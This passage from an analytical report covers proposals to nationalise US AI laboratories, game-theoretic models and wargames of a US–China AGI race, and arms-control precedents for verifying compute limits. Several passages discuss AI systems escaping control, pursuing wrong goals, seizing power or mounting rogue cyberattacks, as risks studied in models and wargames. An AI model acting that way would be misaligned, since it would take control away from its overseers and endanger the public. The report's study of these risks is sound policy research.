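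Local opposition to proposed data centres is a more concrete obstacle. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks this opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had helped block or delay between May 2024 and March 2025. Residents complain about electricity bills, water use, noise and land use, and they include both Republicans and Democrats.

A state project would have an advantage over a private one here, because local zoning rules generally don't bind the federal government on its own land. In 2025 the Department of Energy identified 16 of its sites as possible places for AI data centres. But a project on the scale that Berg and Ho imagined would still need power lines across other people's property, and it would noticeably affect nearby customers' electricity bills.

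### Who wants public ownership, and why

The politicians and writers who favour public ownership mostly want to share the profits or restrain the companies. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, warns that AI could come to function independently of people, and asks who will own and control the future it creates. He wants the government to be able to use the public's shares to block decisions that could harm Americans.

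Some on the left want the state to own more than half of AI companies. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for this on the ground that executives who predict ruin for millions of workers can hardly call it unfair to lose part of their companies. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) rejects the whole approach. It argues that employers want AI to cheapen labour and concentrate power, and that changing who owns the companies would not change this.

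Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders agree with Senator Bernie Sanders that concentrated power is the most urgent danger from AI, but in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* they reject his remedy of taking half the stock.

A milder argument is that a limited public stake would benefit the companies themselves. Tech Policy Press suggests it could ease their crisis of legitimacy, because people no longer trust technology executives to act well on their own. Altman may have had something similar in mind. He has also gone further, musing in public that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", as Slashdot quotes him. The remark is striking because he heads the company that would be taken over, but it is not an offer to sell.

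Opponents of public ownership come from several directions:

- **Sacks** fears a "central government AI" that could watch citizens and rewrite history, and thinks America would not really have won if it beat China and ended up with Chinese-style social control. Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, quotes him as saying that he could almost support the tax as a punishment for executives who had frightened the public. He also warned Republicans that a later Democratic administration would use the same powers against them, according to The Next Web (2026).
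- **The R Street Institute**, a free-market think tank, rejects equity stakes and profit-sharing along with full ownership. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that competition is how a society discovers which technical ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI companies would end up choosing the ideas. He would rather use general taxes and regulations.
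- **Michael Bloomberg**, the former mayor of New York, argues that stakes would turn Washington from a regulator into an investor and breed cronyism, as Fortune (2026) reports.

Thierer's objection matters most for AGI. If nobody knows which method will work, a single project that bets on the wrong one could fall behind even with far more money, as Japan's Fifth Generation project did. His argument is weaker if progress comes mainly from adding compute, because a merged project would have more compute than any competitor.

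These positions leave a race-driven state project with few natural supporters. Those most eager to beat China, such as Sacks, generally want private companies to do it, while the strongest supporters of public ownership tend to distrust the race. The USCC's commissioners and Aschenbrenner want both a race and a state project, but neither major party has adopted that position.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, which made this harder. They have promised to scrutinize the Pentagon's contracts and investments intensely, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute expects them to look into the government's equity stakes, which the administration acquired without congressional approval. The administration could hardly buy a frontier company the same way, so a Democratic Congress would have to approve the largest purchase in the country's history for a Republican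 president. A severe enough shock might produce such a vote, as the pandemic did in 2020, but Congress would probably attach conditions on safety and oversight.

### One project or several

Even if the government had the legal authority, money, staff and votes to merge the laboratories, whether it should do so would still be an open question.

One argument for merging the companies is that it would help protect their models from theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. Another argument is that a merger would reduce domestic rivalry. If Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke are right that American companies mostly race one another, it would remove much of the pressure to hurry, because a single project could stop to examine a dangerous model without losing customers to a domestic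 competitor.

In a 2024 essay, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argued tentatively against merging Western efforts into a single project. They thought a merger might help or hurt security, and might calm or intensify the race depending on how China reacted. They were more confident that it would concentrate power.

How much this matters depends on what AGI can do. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes an extreme case, which it calls speculative. The first project to build superintelligence might quickly automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. Whoever ran the project would then decide whether to give any of that power back. A private company with the same lead would be at least as alarming, so the argument applies to any single project with a long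 lead. It favours having several developers close enough in capability that the others could stop any one of them from abusing its power.

Bostrom adds that a nationalised project is less democratic than it sounds. Even if every American had an equal say, 95.8% of the world's people would have none. He also doubts that Americans would have much say, since even Roosevelt's vice president, Harry Truman, learned of the Manhattan Project only after Roosevelt died. AGI would make such secrecy more dangerous, because a leader who could automate intelligence analysis, policing and military work could seize power with the help of far fewer people.

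Bostrom would instead keep AGI in companies whose shares people and governments worldwide can buy, with perhaps a 20% limit for any one country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to expropriate them. Rivals would then have a share of the profits and some votes, which would give them a little less reason to race. Bostrom measures the difference with the Gini coefficient, a scale of inequality from 0 to 1. He gets about 0.96 for an American national project and 0.90 to 0.92 for global stock ownership, which is an improvement but still extremely unequal.

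A government that believed a company was about to build a decisive weapon would have strong reasons to break its promise to foreign shareholders, and Chinese investors would know this. Washington has also spent 2026 trying to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips abroad, so it is hard to imagine it selling China a fifth of OpenAI. Bostrom concedes that shares wouldn't persuade rivals to give up their own projects today and might only make those projects less urgent. But his point about how rivals would react to nationalisation holds up even if his alternative is unworkable. Chinese readers took the modest Genesis Mission as a sign of American intentions, and they would draw much stronger conclusions from a merger of every leading laboratory.

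I find the security argument less persuasive than Aschenbrenner does. The state can vet staff, guard buildings and set security standards at several companies without merging them. Merging them would leave fewer places to defend, but a spy who got into one would find everything there, as Fuchs did at Los Alamos. The benefit of ending rivalry between domestic companies is harder to get without a merger, though regulation could provide some of it if the rules made every company stop at the same point.

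### Safeguards for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a merger is wise and asks how to make one less dangerous. She proposes seven features, based partly on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance:

1. Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in compute, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list agreed in advance.
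2. Both staff and leaders can order an emergency pause, and each new stage of development begins only after the team has made a positive case that it is safe.
3. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, approves or rejects major steps such as training a new model.
4. Internal auditors examine how the project manages risk, while a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe at every checkpoint.
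5. A geopolitics division follows rivals' progress and prepares for crises, including stolen weights and an attempt by insiders to seize power.
6. Researchers develop ways to check compliance with a future international agreement.
7. The board limits how much authority AI systems have when they carry out AI research themselves.

As a precedent for handling urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to send critical messages to the president. In its first year, it cut the delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. She would also give dissenting researchers a representative to argue their case, so that they could stay anonymous and still get a decision.

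She wants the leadership to stay willing to abandon the race if the evidence shows that nobody can build AGI safely. That may be the hardest safeguard to keep, because Congress would have paid for the project in order to win, and the Manhattan Project continued after the original reason for it had gone.

The board is also legally weak. Congress could give its members a veto, but a president who could dismiss them could get around the veto, and the Supreme Court has in recent years narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. Companies that dislike an order can go to court, as Anthropic did. If the government owned the laboratory, objections would come from employees with security clearances, who could take them outside the project only to the few members of Congress allowed to know about it.

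## Formal models and wargames of a race between states

Whether one merged American project would be safer than several companies depends partly on how China would respond to it. Nobody can test that in advance, so researchers use game theory and wargames instead. Game theorists specify what each side wants and knows, then work out what it would do if it reasoned well. Wargame designers give people the roles of presidents, ministers and chief executives and watch what they decide. Both methods are good for tracing how one decision leads to another but poor for estimating how likely any such sequence is, because the results depend heavily on what the designers assumed.

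### Cutting corners to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described a race in which a team can get ahead by taking fewer precautions. A team could be a company or a state. The race works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
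3. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
5. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The most skilled team usually wins the race when μ, the importance of skill relative to skipping precautions, is large, but when μ is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

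Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing to a rival. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which are 1/n of the total. The gain and the loss balance when

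s = μ / (e × n)

If that exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. Two bitter rivals (e = 1) with μ = 1 each choose a safety level of one half, so their race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
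|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams and more enmity make these races more dangerous, while a larger role for talent makes them safer. Knowledge of the teams' capabilities raises the risk in every row. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks because it would probably lose by being careful. A strong team can be careful unless it knows that a rival is close behind. When all teams know every team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, e, so two bitter and nearly equal rivals take almost no precautions.

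In the model, a government that merges its laboratories can raise or lower the risk, depending on how many competitors the merger removes and how much it increases enmity with the one that remains. The risk in the first column depends on the number of teams multiplied by their enmity. Suppose three teams with an enmity of 0.5 become two, but enmity doubles because the two are now rival states instead of competing companies. With μ = 1, the risk rises from 33% to 50%. If there had been five teams to begin with, merging down to two with the same doubling of enmity would have lowered the risk from 60% to 50%.

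The model is too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts. No team in it can leave the race, negotiate or attack a rival, and precautions always slow a team down. In reality, some safety work helps a company, since customers prefer an AI system that does what they ask. All teams in the model are also equally hostile to one another, which poorly describes two American companies and a Chinese one.

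### What rivals know about each other

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck. They modelled two states and added a quantity called decisiveness, m, which determines how much a given lead is worth:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × lead))

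A state whose score is 0.5 higher than its rival's wins 62% of the time when decisiveness (m) is 1, and 99% of the time when it is 10. Decisiveness is low when nobody knows what will work and high when everyone knows the method and only has to carry it out.

Greater decisiveness usually makes the race more dangerous, because cutting corners is then more likely to win it. It also changes the effect of knowing a rival's capability. States compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but drop their precautions if they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that full knowledge of a rival's capability makes the race safer than knowing only one's own, except when decisiveness is high. In one of their simulations, this result reversed when decisiveness (m) reached about 6.

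They also considered races in which the loser runs risky tests too. Both states then take less care, because part of the benefit of one state's caution goes to the other. If one government minds a disaster less than the other does, it takes less care, and its more cautious rival responds by taking less care too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with several Cold War episodes. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States built more than 1,000 by 1965. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4, compared with its own 40. Better information might have prevented much of that build-up. By contrast, the public launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the US government that a close rival had launched a satellite first, and President Eisenhower sped up a satellite programme he had neglected. South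 Africa kept its nuclear weapons secret and did not set off a race.

These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence that it is right. The missile gap is also an awkward example because it was mostly about how many missiles each side had, and Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves distinguish races to build more weapons from races to invent a new one.

The atomic bomb is a better example of changing decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists still published important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast roughly how long the work would take, and they had become secretive and hurried. AI may be moving in the same direction. Companies have a rough recipe, and tests of released models show rivals roughly where they stand. In the race model, the most dangerous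 race is one that is decisive, visible and close. A wide American lead would reduce that danger, but nobody knows how many months ahead the Americans would need to be.

### The case for racing

The belief that a state should race rests on four assumptions, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out before arguing against the conclusion:

- It is technically possible to build AGI soon.
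- A state that controls AGI while its rivals don't can dominate them.
- A state's security depends on who gets that power.
- At least one rival is racing or probably will.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also give three arguments that strengthen the case. If AGI can cure diseases and speed up growth, people would be better off having it sooner. Researchers may need more capable models to learn how to control them, so slowing down AI could slow down safety research too. And an intelligence explosion could quickly turn a small lead into a large one.

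A government can accept that AGI is dangerous and still decide to race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example, although it argues against racing. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back, and considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about national survival would build superintelligence, because the 10% risk is smaller.

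A large lead could also be good for safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, when all competitors know each other's capabilities, the leader takes more precautions the further ahead it is. A state two years ahead could spend one of those years on testing.

If the case for racing is right, the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a dilemma of this kind. It was published by RAND, an American research institute that does much of its work for the US government. In the paper's first model, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but both states end up sabotaging each other. The paper then adds sudden "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and each addition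 makes the contest less stable. The result for repeated play is slightly surprising, since players who expect to meet again often have a reason to cooperate.

### The same assumptions, turned against the race

Katzke and Futerman accept two assumptions behind the case for racing but argue that both are reasons not to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a military advantage large enough to overpower every rival. The second is that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman infer three dangers from these assumptions.

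One risk is war. If Beijing thought an American project would make China's nuclear weapons useless, it would have a strong reason to attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. Washington would be safer if China hadn't grasped the stakes, but then there would be no Chinese project to beat. Washington could try to hide its own project, though data centres of that size are hard to hide. China might also hold back because it expected to win, but that would mean a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Without better security, Chinese spies could steal the model and erase the American lead, but preventing theft would give China more reason to attack.

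Another danger is that the state loses control of its AI. A system that could defeat any army would then be as dangerous to the state that built it as to any rival. A decisive advantage also implies that AI had improved too quickly for rivals to catch up, which would have left safety researchers equally little time to develop new methods of control.

The last danger is the concentration of power at home, which Hadshar and Davidson also feared a merged project would cause. A race would increase this danger by leaving the public no time to have a say. Katzke and Futerman conclude that an American victory could destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to defend.

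The argument about control is the hardest for advocates of racing to answer. They could reply that AI will improve gradually enough for researchers to keep up, but then rivals could probably keep up too, and coming first would matter less. The risk of war is harder to judge. The Soviet Union learned of the American bomb project through its spies and responded by building its own bomb, but the two countries were allies at the time.

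In their political argument, Katzke and Futerman treat a state as a single actor that wants to survive. But governments consist of people, and a president who would control the system might see the concentration of power as a reason to build it.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained and races only if it expects the other to race. The governments would then need mutual confidence more than punishments. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if neither races and 1 if both do, while a lone racer gets 2 and its rival 0. A state with those payoffs should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

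### A worked example

RAND has published another model that is meant to be neutral in this debate. In it, a government weighs the benefit it expects from being first against risks such as losing control of AGI. A small example shows how much can depend on that judgement. Suppose that:

- each state gets 3 if neither races;
- a state that succeeds gets 5, and its rival gets 0;
- a catastrophe costs each state 5, whoever caused it;
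- two racers are equally likely to win;
- any race ends in catastrophe with probability p.

A state that races alone gets 5 with probability 1 − p and −5 with probability p, for an average of 5 − 10p. If both race, each wins half of the races that don't end in catastrophe, so each averages 2.5(1 − p) − 5p, or 2.5 − 7.5p.

| What happens | Average payoff to one state | If p = 0.1 | If p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
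| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 5 − 10p | 4 | 1 |
| Both race | 2.5 − 7.5p | 1.75 | −0.5 |
| Only its rival races | −5p | −0.5 | −2 |

If its rival is restrained, a state does better by racing only when 5 − 10p is more than 3, that is, when p is below 0.2. If its rival is already racing, a state does better by racing too, unless catastrophe is certain. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 0.2 and a trust dilemma when p is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, a state facing a restrained rival is indifferent between racing and restraint.

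The two states may disagree about p. If Washington puts it at 0.1 and Beijing at 0.4, Washington will race whatever Beijing does. Beijing would hold back if Washington did, but if it knows Washington's estimate, it expects Washington to race and therefore races too. Washington's low estimate is then enough to make both race. By their own estimates, Washington gets 1.75 and Beijing gets −0.5, and both would have preferred the 3 that mutual restraint offers.

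Reassurance from Beijing wouldn't help in this case, because Washington isn't racing out of fear. Washington would hold back if new evidence raised its estimate above 0.2, or if Beijing kept to the agreement and Washington would lose more by breaking it than the 1 it hopes to gain by racing alone. The same would apply to Beijing if the roles were reversed.

When both states put p above 0.2, trust becomes the problem, and the amount of trust they need varies enormously. A state should hold back if the chance that its rival will do the same is greater than

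2.5(1 − p) / (0.5 + 7.5p)

That is 79% when p is 0.25, 43% when it is 0.4 and 20% when it is 0.6. Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement could work even if the means of checking it were far from perfect. That is reasonable if governments are very frightened of AGI, but moderately frightened governments would need much more assurance.

The results also depend on valuing a rival's victory at 0. Katzke and Futerman's realist governments consider being at a rival's mercy as bad as a catastrophe. If a rival's victory is worth −5 instead, the dividing line stays at 0.2, but the confidence needed at p = 0.4 rises from 43% to 60%. A government that fears losing more therefore needs more confidence in its rival.

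The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, though Armstrong and colleagues found that competition makes teams less careful. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% with one racer and 50% with two. If one state races, racing is then worth −1.25 to the other and holding back is worth −0.5. Each state still wants to race if the other doesn't, but would rather hold back if the other does. This game, known as chicken, gives each government a reason to commit early and publicly to racing in the hope that the other will give up, which is a different danger from mistrust.

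### Objections to racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that advocates of racing expect too much from progress in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. They list five ways AI could lead to catastrophe:

- AI systems with the wrong goals take power.
- Whoever controls a powerful AI misuses it.
- A state starts a war to stop its rival from getting AGI.
- One disruption after another leaves society unable to recover.
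- People gradually hand over power to AI because their competitors are doing so.

Better alignment would directly solve only the problem of AI systems with the wrong goals. Most of the other problems also require laws, treaties and changes in institutions. More capable AI might speed up some of that work, but it can't ensure that two governments will trust each other by a given date.

They answer the claim that safety researchers need better models to study. Much safety research aims to find out whether a model is dangerous. A warning is of little use if the developer has too much to lose by stopping, and developers in a race have a lot to lose. If racing doubled the speed of development, researchers would also have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one arrived.

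Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question whether winning the race would bring dominance. If AI improved in numbered levels, a state with AI at level 30 might overpower one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Rivals could stay close by stealing models or sabotaging the leader's work.

They express their argument as a series of changes to a table of payoffs. They warn that only the order of the numbers matters:

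| Stage of the argument | Neither races | Races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubts about dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a trust dilemma because the value of racing alone falls and the value of mutual restraint then rises. The risks of a race, which take up much of the paper, don't by themselves change what either state should do. They make mutual racing worse, but a state that expected its rival to hold back would still prefer to race.

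In one respect they are too generous to their opponents. To account for the risks, they lower the payoff when both states race, but they leave the lone racer's payoff at 4 until they question dominance. A lone racer can also lose control of its AI, and in the worked example that danger alone produces a trust dilemma once p passes 0.2.

The last change is more doubtful. It raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation could bring shared safety research, joint rules and less risk of war. This assumes that cooperation works, and the paper leaves open how likely governments are to achieve it. An advocate of racing can accept that a good agreement would be worth 5 and still think the one on offer would be worth 2.

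Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave open the harder question of what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to do so. A state can also try to change its rival's mind through cooperation or deterrence. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks China will inevitably race. It is less helpful to an official who thinks China is 70% likely to race, because holding back might lower that probability only slightly.

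They also argued in 2025 that there was no race to AGI yet. Governments were investing little in frontier AI, researchers moved freely between countries, and many leading models were open-weight. Some of this evidence had weakened by late 2026. Beijing now restricts travel by leading AI researchers, and American companies have limited the release of their strongest cyber models. But private money still pays for nearly all American frontier AI, and Chinese companies still publish the weights of very capable models.

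### Wargames

Formal models leave out panic, misunderstanding and office politics, but wargames include some of these because people play them. Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of very powerful AI, has been running for years, and its facilitators have described 43 games and almost 200 hours of play. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), four teams typically represent technology companies and governments such as the United States and China. Teams decide how to use their talent and resources, and can make some moves in secret.

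The teams playing companies generally ended up racing one another. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it a lower priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI. Axios reports that the designers have become more worried about this over time. Teams also reached international agreements in several games, though these weren't always robust.

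It is unclear how often governments in the game turned to force. Axios writes that they "sometimes" did. Katzke and Futerman, who cite the game as evidence that a race could lead to war, write that runners-up "regularly" did. Even an exact count would reveal little about real governments, because the game assumes that transformative AI is possible and players know that the story is heading towards it. Players can also order an attack without killing anyone or having to face voters afterwards.

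Players' experience also affects how a game goes. In one game, two people played the United States and one each played China, Alphabet and the Chinese company Tencent. The China player had played before and soon put large resources into secret moves. That bold strategy may have had more to do with the player than with China.

A second group of exercises is based on *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that describes a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. Players can take the roles of the two governments, the leading companies, Europe and people who work on AI safety. Another player takes the role of the AI and draws its goals at random, so the others don't know whether it is on their side.

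The organisers can change how worried and competent a government is. In one version, an unusually capable and frightened American administration leads an agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. In another, China is the capable and frightened government, and it rejects American dominance as firmly as human extinction. These exercises are useful for exploring what a willing government could achieve. But a pause in the first version is not evidence that Washington would want one, because the organisers wrote that wish into the role.

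In *AI 2027*, China begins to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026. In reality, there was no public sign of this by the end of that year. Games that pick up the story after that point begin with a Chinese state project already under way, so they can't show whether China would start one.

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises focus on one government. Participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the US president in a crisis. According to RAND, a simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present possible responses, and the group recommends one to the president.

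The scenario closest to a government-led race is Two Moonshots, in which China has started an ambitious AGI programme and an American company asks Washington for support. According to RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on this scenario, participants often favoured capital investment and looser energy regulations. They also looked for ways to give AI laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data, and wanted a framework for government and companies to work together. Most of these measures would help private companies compete, which is close to what Washington has done. But the scenario may have steered participants towards such measures by presenting a company that was asking for help.

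Participants also had to judge whether the Chinese timetable and the company's technical claims were credible. Real officials would have the same problem. The company would know more than they did, and it would have a financial interest in frightening them.

In another scenario, Robot Insurgency, rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. RAND ran the scenario four times, and its report on those sessions, *Infinite Potential*, found that participants wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. A government that wrongly blamed China could start the confrontation it feared, even if neither side had planned a race.

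All participants in the RAND exercises play the American side. The exercises can therefore show what advisers in Washington might recommend on the first day of a crisis, but not how China might misread the recommendation and respond.

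## Whether rivals could settle the race by agreement or deterrence

Governments have been trying to limit one another's most dangerous weapons since 1946, and their first attempt was the most ambitious. This long record can be compared with the models and wargames.

### The Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists, including Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority should control the world's uranium and run every plant that could make material for a bomb. Their main reason was that this would make cheating easier to detect. A country can use the same kind of plant for electricity or for weapons, so inspectors in nationally owned plants would always be arguing about intentions. If the authority alone were allowed to run such plants, any plant in national hands would be proof of cheating.

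Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations that June, added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban nuclear weapons and destroy the existing ones before they discussed controls. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. A UN commission endorsed the plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union abstained, and it could veto the plan in the Security Council. The talks made no progress after that.

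The American plan required the Soviets to stop bomb work while the Americans kept their bombs and their knowledge, and the Soviet plan required the Americans to disarm first in return for a promise. Even friendlier governments would have found either sequence hard to accept, though Stalin already had a bomb project and good spies, and may well have refused any version. Talks about AGI would run into the same difficulty whenever one side was ahead, because that side would want proof before giving anything up and the side behind would want a concession before stopping.

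### What later treaties limited

Later negotiators asked for less and got more:

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Their own sensors | Testing continued underground |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to more countries | International inspectors at civilian plants | Most countries complied, but North Korea left and built a bomb |
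| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Defences against long-range missiles | Satellites | The United States withdrew in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Making or keeping biological weapons | No inspections | The Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | Inspections on site | Both sides destroyed their missiles, and the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating |
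| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Making, keeping or using chemical weapons | International inspectors | Members destroyed their declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used undeclared ones |
| New START, 2010 | Deployed long-range nuclear warheads, to 1,550 each | Inspections and exchanges of data | It expired in February 2026 |

Nothing has replaced New START. When Trump met Xi and Vladimir Putin together in November 2026, the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

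Most of this table fits Ted Greenwood's 1986 finding that no agreement had held back a technology the United States both wanted and could build. Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk also quotes the one clear exception Greenwood allowed on the Soviet side, which is that the 1979 SALT II agreement may have limited how many separately aimed warheads the Soviet Union put on its existing missiles. In 1987 Greenwood called the INF Treaty arguably more significant, but he thought it stopped one application of a known technology and did not restrict technical development.

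The word "wanted" makes Greenwood's claim hard to refute. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, when the United States could certainly build them, but his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal, so one can say he didn't want them. One could dismiss almost any successful agreement this way, but that would overlook one of the main things agreements do. A government often wants a weapon only because it expects its rival to have one, and it may stop wanting the weapon once it can check that the rival isn't building one.

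Missile defence is the best counterexample, though most of it happened after Greenwood wrote. In the 1980s President Reagan wanted a partly space-based defence, which the 1972 treaty barred him from testing fully. His administration tried to reinterpret the treaty, but Congress held it to the stricter reading. The technology was also far from ready, so the treaty was only part of the reason for the delay. In 1999 Congress made a national missile defence official policy, but the military did not install the first interceptors, in Alaska, until 2004, after President George W. Bush had withdrawn from the treaty. A treaty can therefore delay something a government wants until a president decides to leave it, and for AGI a delay of several years could matter a great deal.

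Tomasik lists biological weapons, chemical weapons and blinding lasers as bans that worked reasonably well. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is a closer precedent for an AGI agreement, because the two superpowers promised not to put nuclear weapons in orbit before either had done so. But generals had little use for orbital bombs when ground-based missiles were cheaper and more accurate. Countries gave up little by joining any of these bans, whereas AGI would be worth trillions of dollars commercially, and many officials think it could decide a war.

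Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which covered a similarly valuable technology, countries without nuclear weapons accepted inspectors in return for help with nuclear power, and most have complied. But the treaty let the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 keep theirs, so it is a poor precedent for getting the leaders to stop. The treaties that did restrain the United States and the Soviet Union came after both had thousands of warheads and could destroy each other. An AGI agreement would have to restrain the leaders before any of them had AGI, while each could still hope to win the race.

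### What an AGI agreement would have to limit

The legal scholar John McGinnis, whom Tomasik quotes, thought international institutions could not verify a ban on AI weapons. He wrote this when AI researchers could do important work on a few ordinary computers. The largest training runs now need very expensive chips in very large buildings, and inspectors could look for both.

An agreement could limit any of four things, and a good one would probably limit several:

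| Limit | How to check it | What the checks would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | Records from the chips, which inspectors compare with the finished model | Runs on undeclared chips, and better methods that need less computing |
| Number of chips | Factory records, registration of large clusters, spot counts | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| Research on more capable AI | Interviews, whistleblowers, watching what leading researchers publish | Ideas that a few people can test on small machines |
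| Deployment | Tests of released models, inspection of data centres | Secret use inside a company or an army |

Tracking AI chips is the most promising way to verify an agreement because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory, then count the chips in data centres. The aim is to know where the chips are, which does not require banning them all.

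But the accounts would have to be very accurate. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If 1% of them went missing, those 200,000 H100e could do about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days at 40% efficiency, which is more than Grok 4, the largest publicly known training run, required. An error of 1% is small for most stocktaking, and nobody was keeping such accounts when the chips already sold left the factory.

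Satellites and electricity records could help find the missing chips. Repeating Grok 4's training run in 100 days would take about 145,000 H100e, which would use some 160 megawatts if they drew as much power per H100e as OpenAI's data centres do. A site of that size needs substations and cooling equipment that are clearly visible from above. But the same run split across ten sites would use 16 megawatts at each, and ten ordinary-looking commercial data centres would attract no attention. Splitting the run would make the engineering harder and the training slower. Satellites also can't show what the chips inside a building are computing.

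For that, somebody has to look at the chips. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit described one way to do it:

1. While a large model is training, each chip occasionally saves a compressed record of the model's weights.
2. The developer keeps a log of the data and settings it used.
3. Inspectors pick a random sample of chips and read their records.
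4. They redo short stretches of the training from the log and check that the results match the records.

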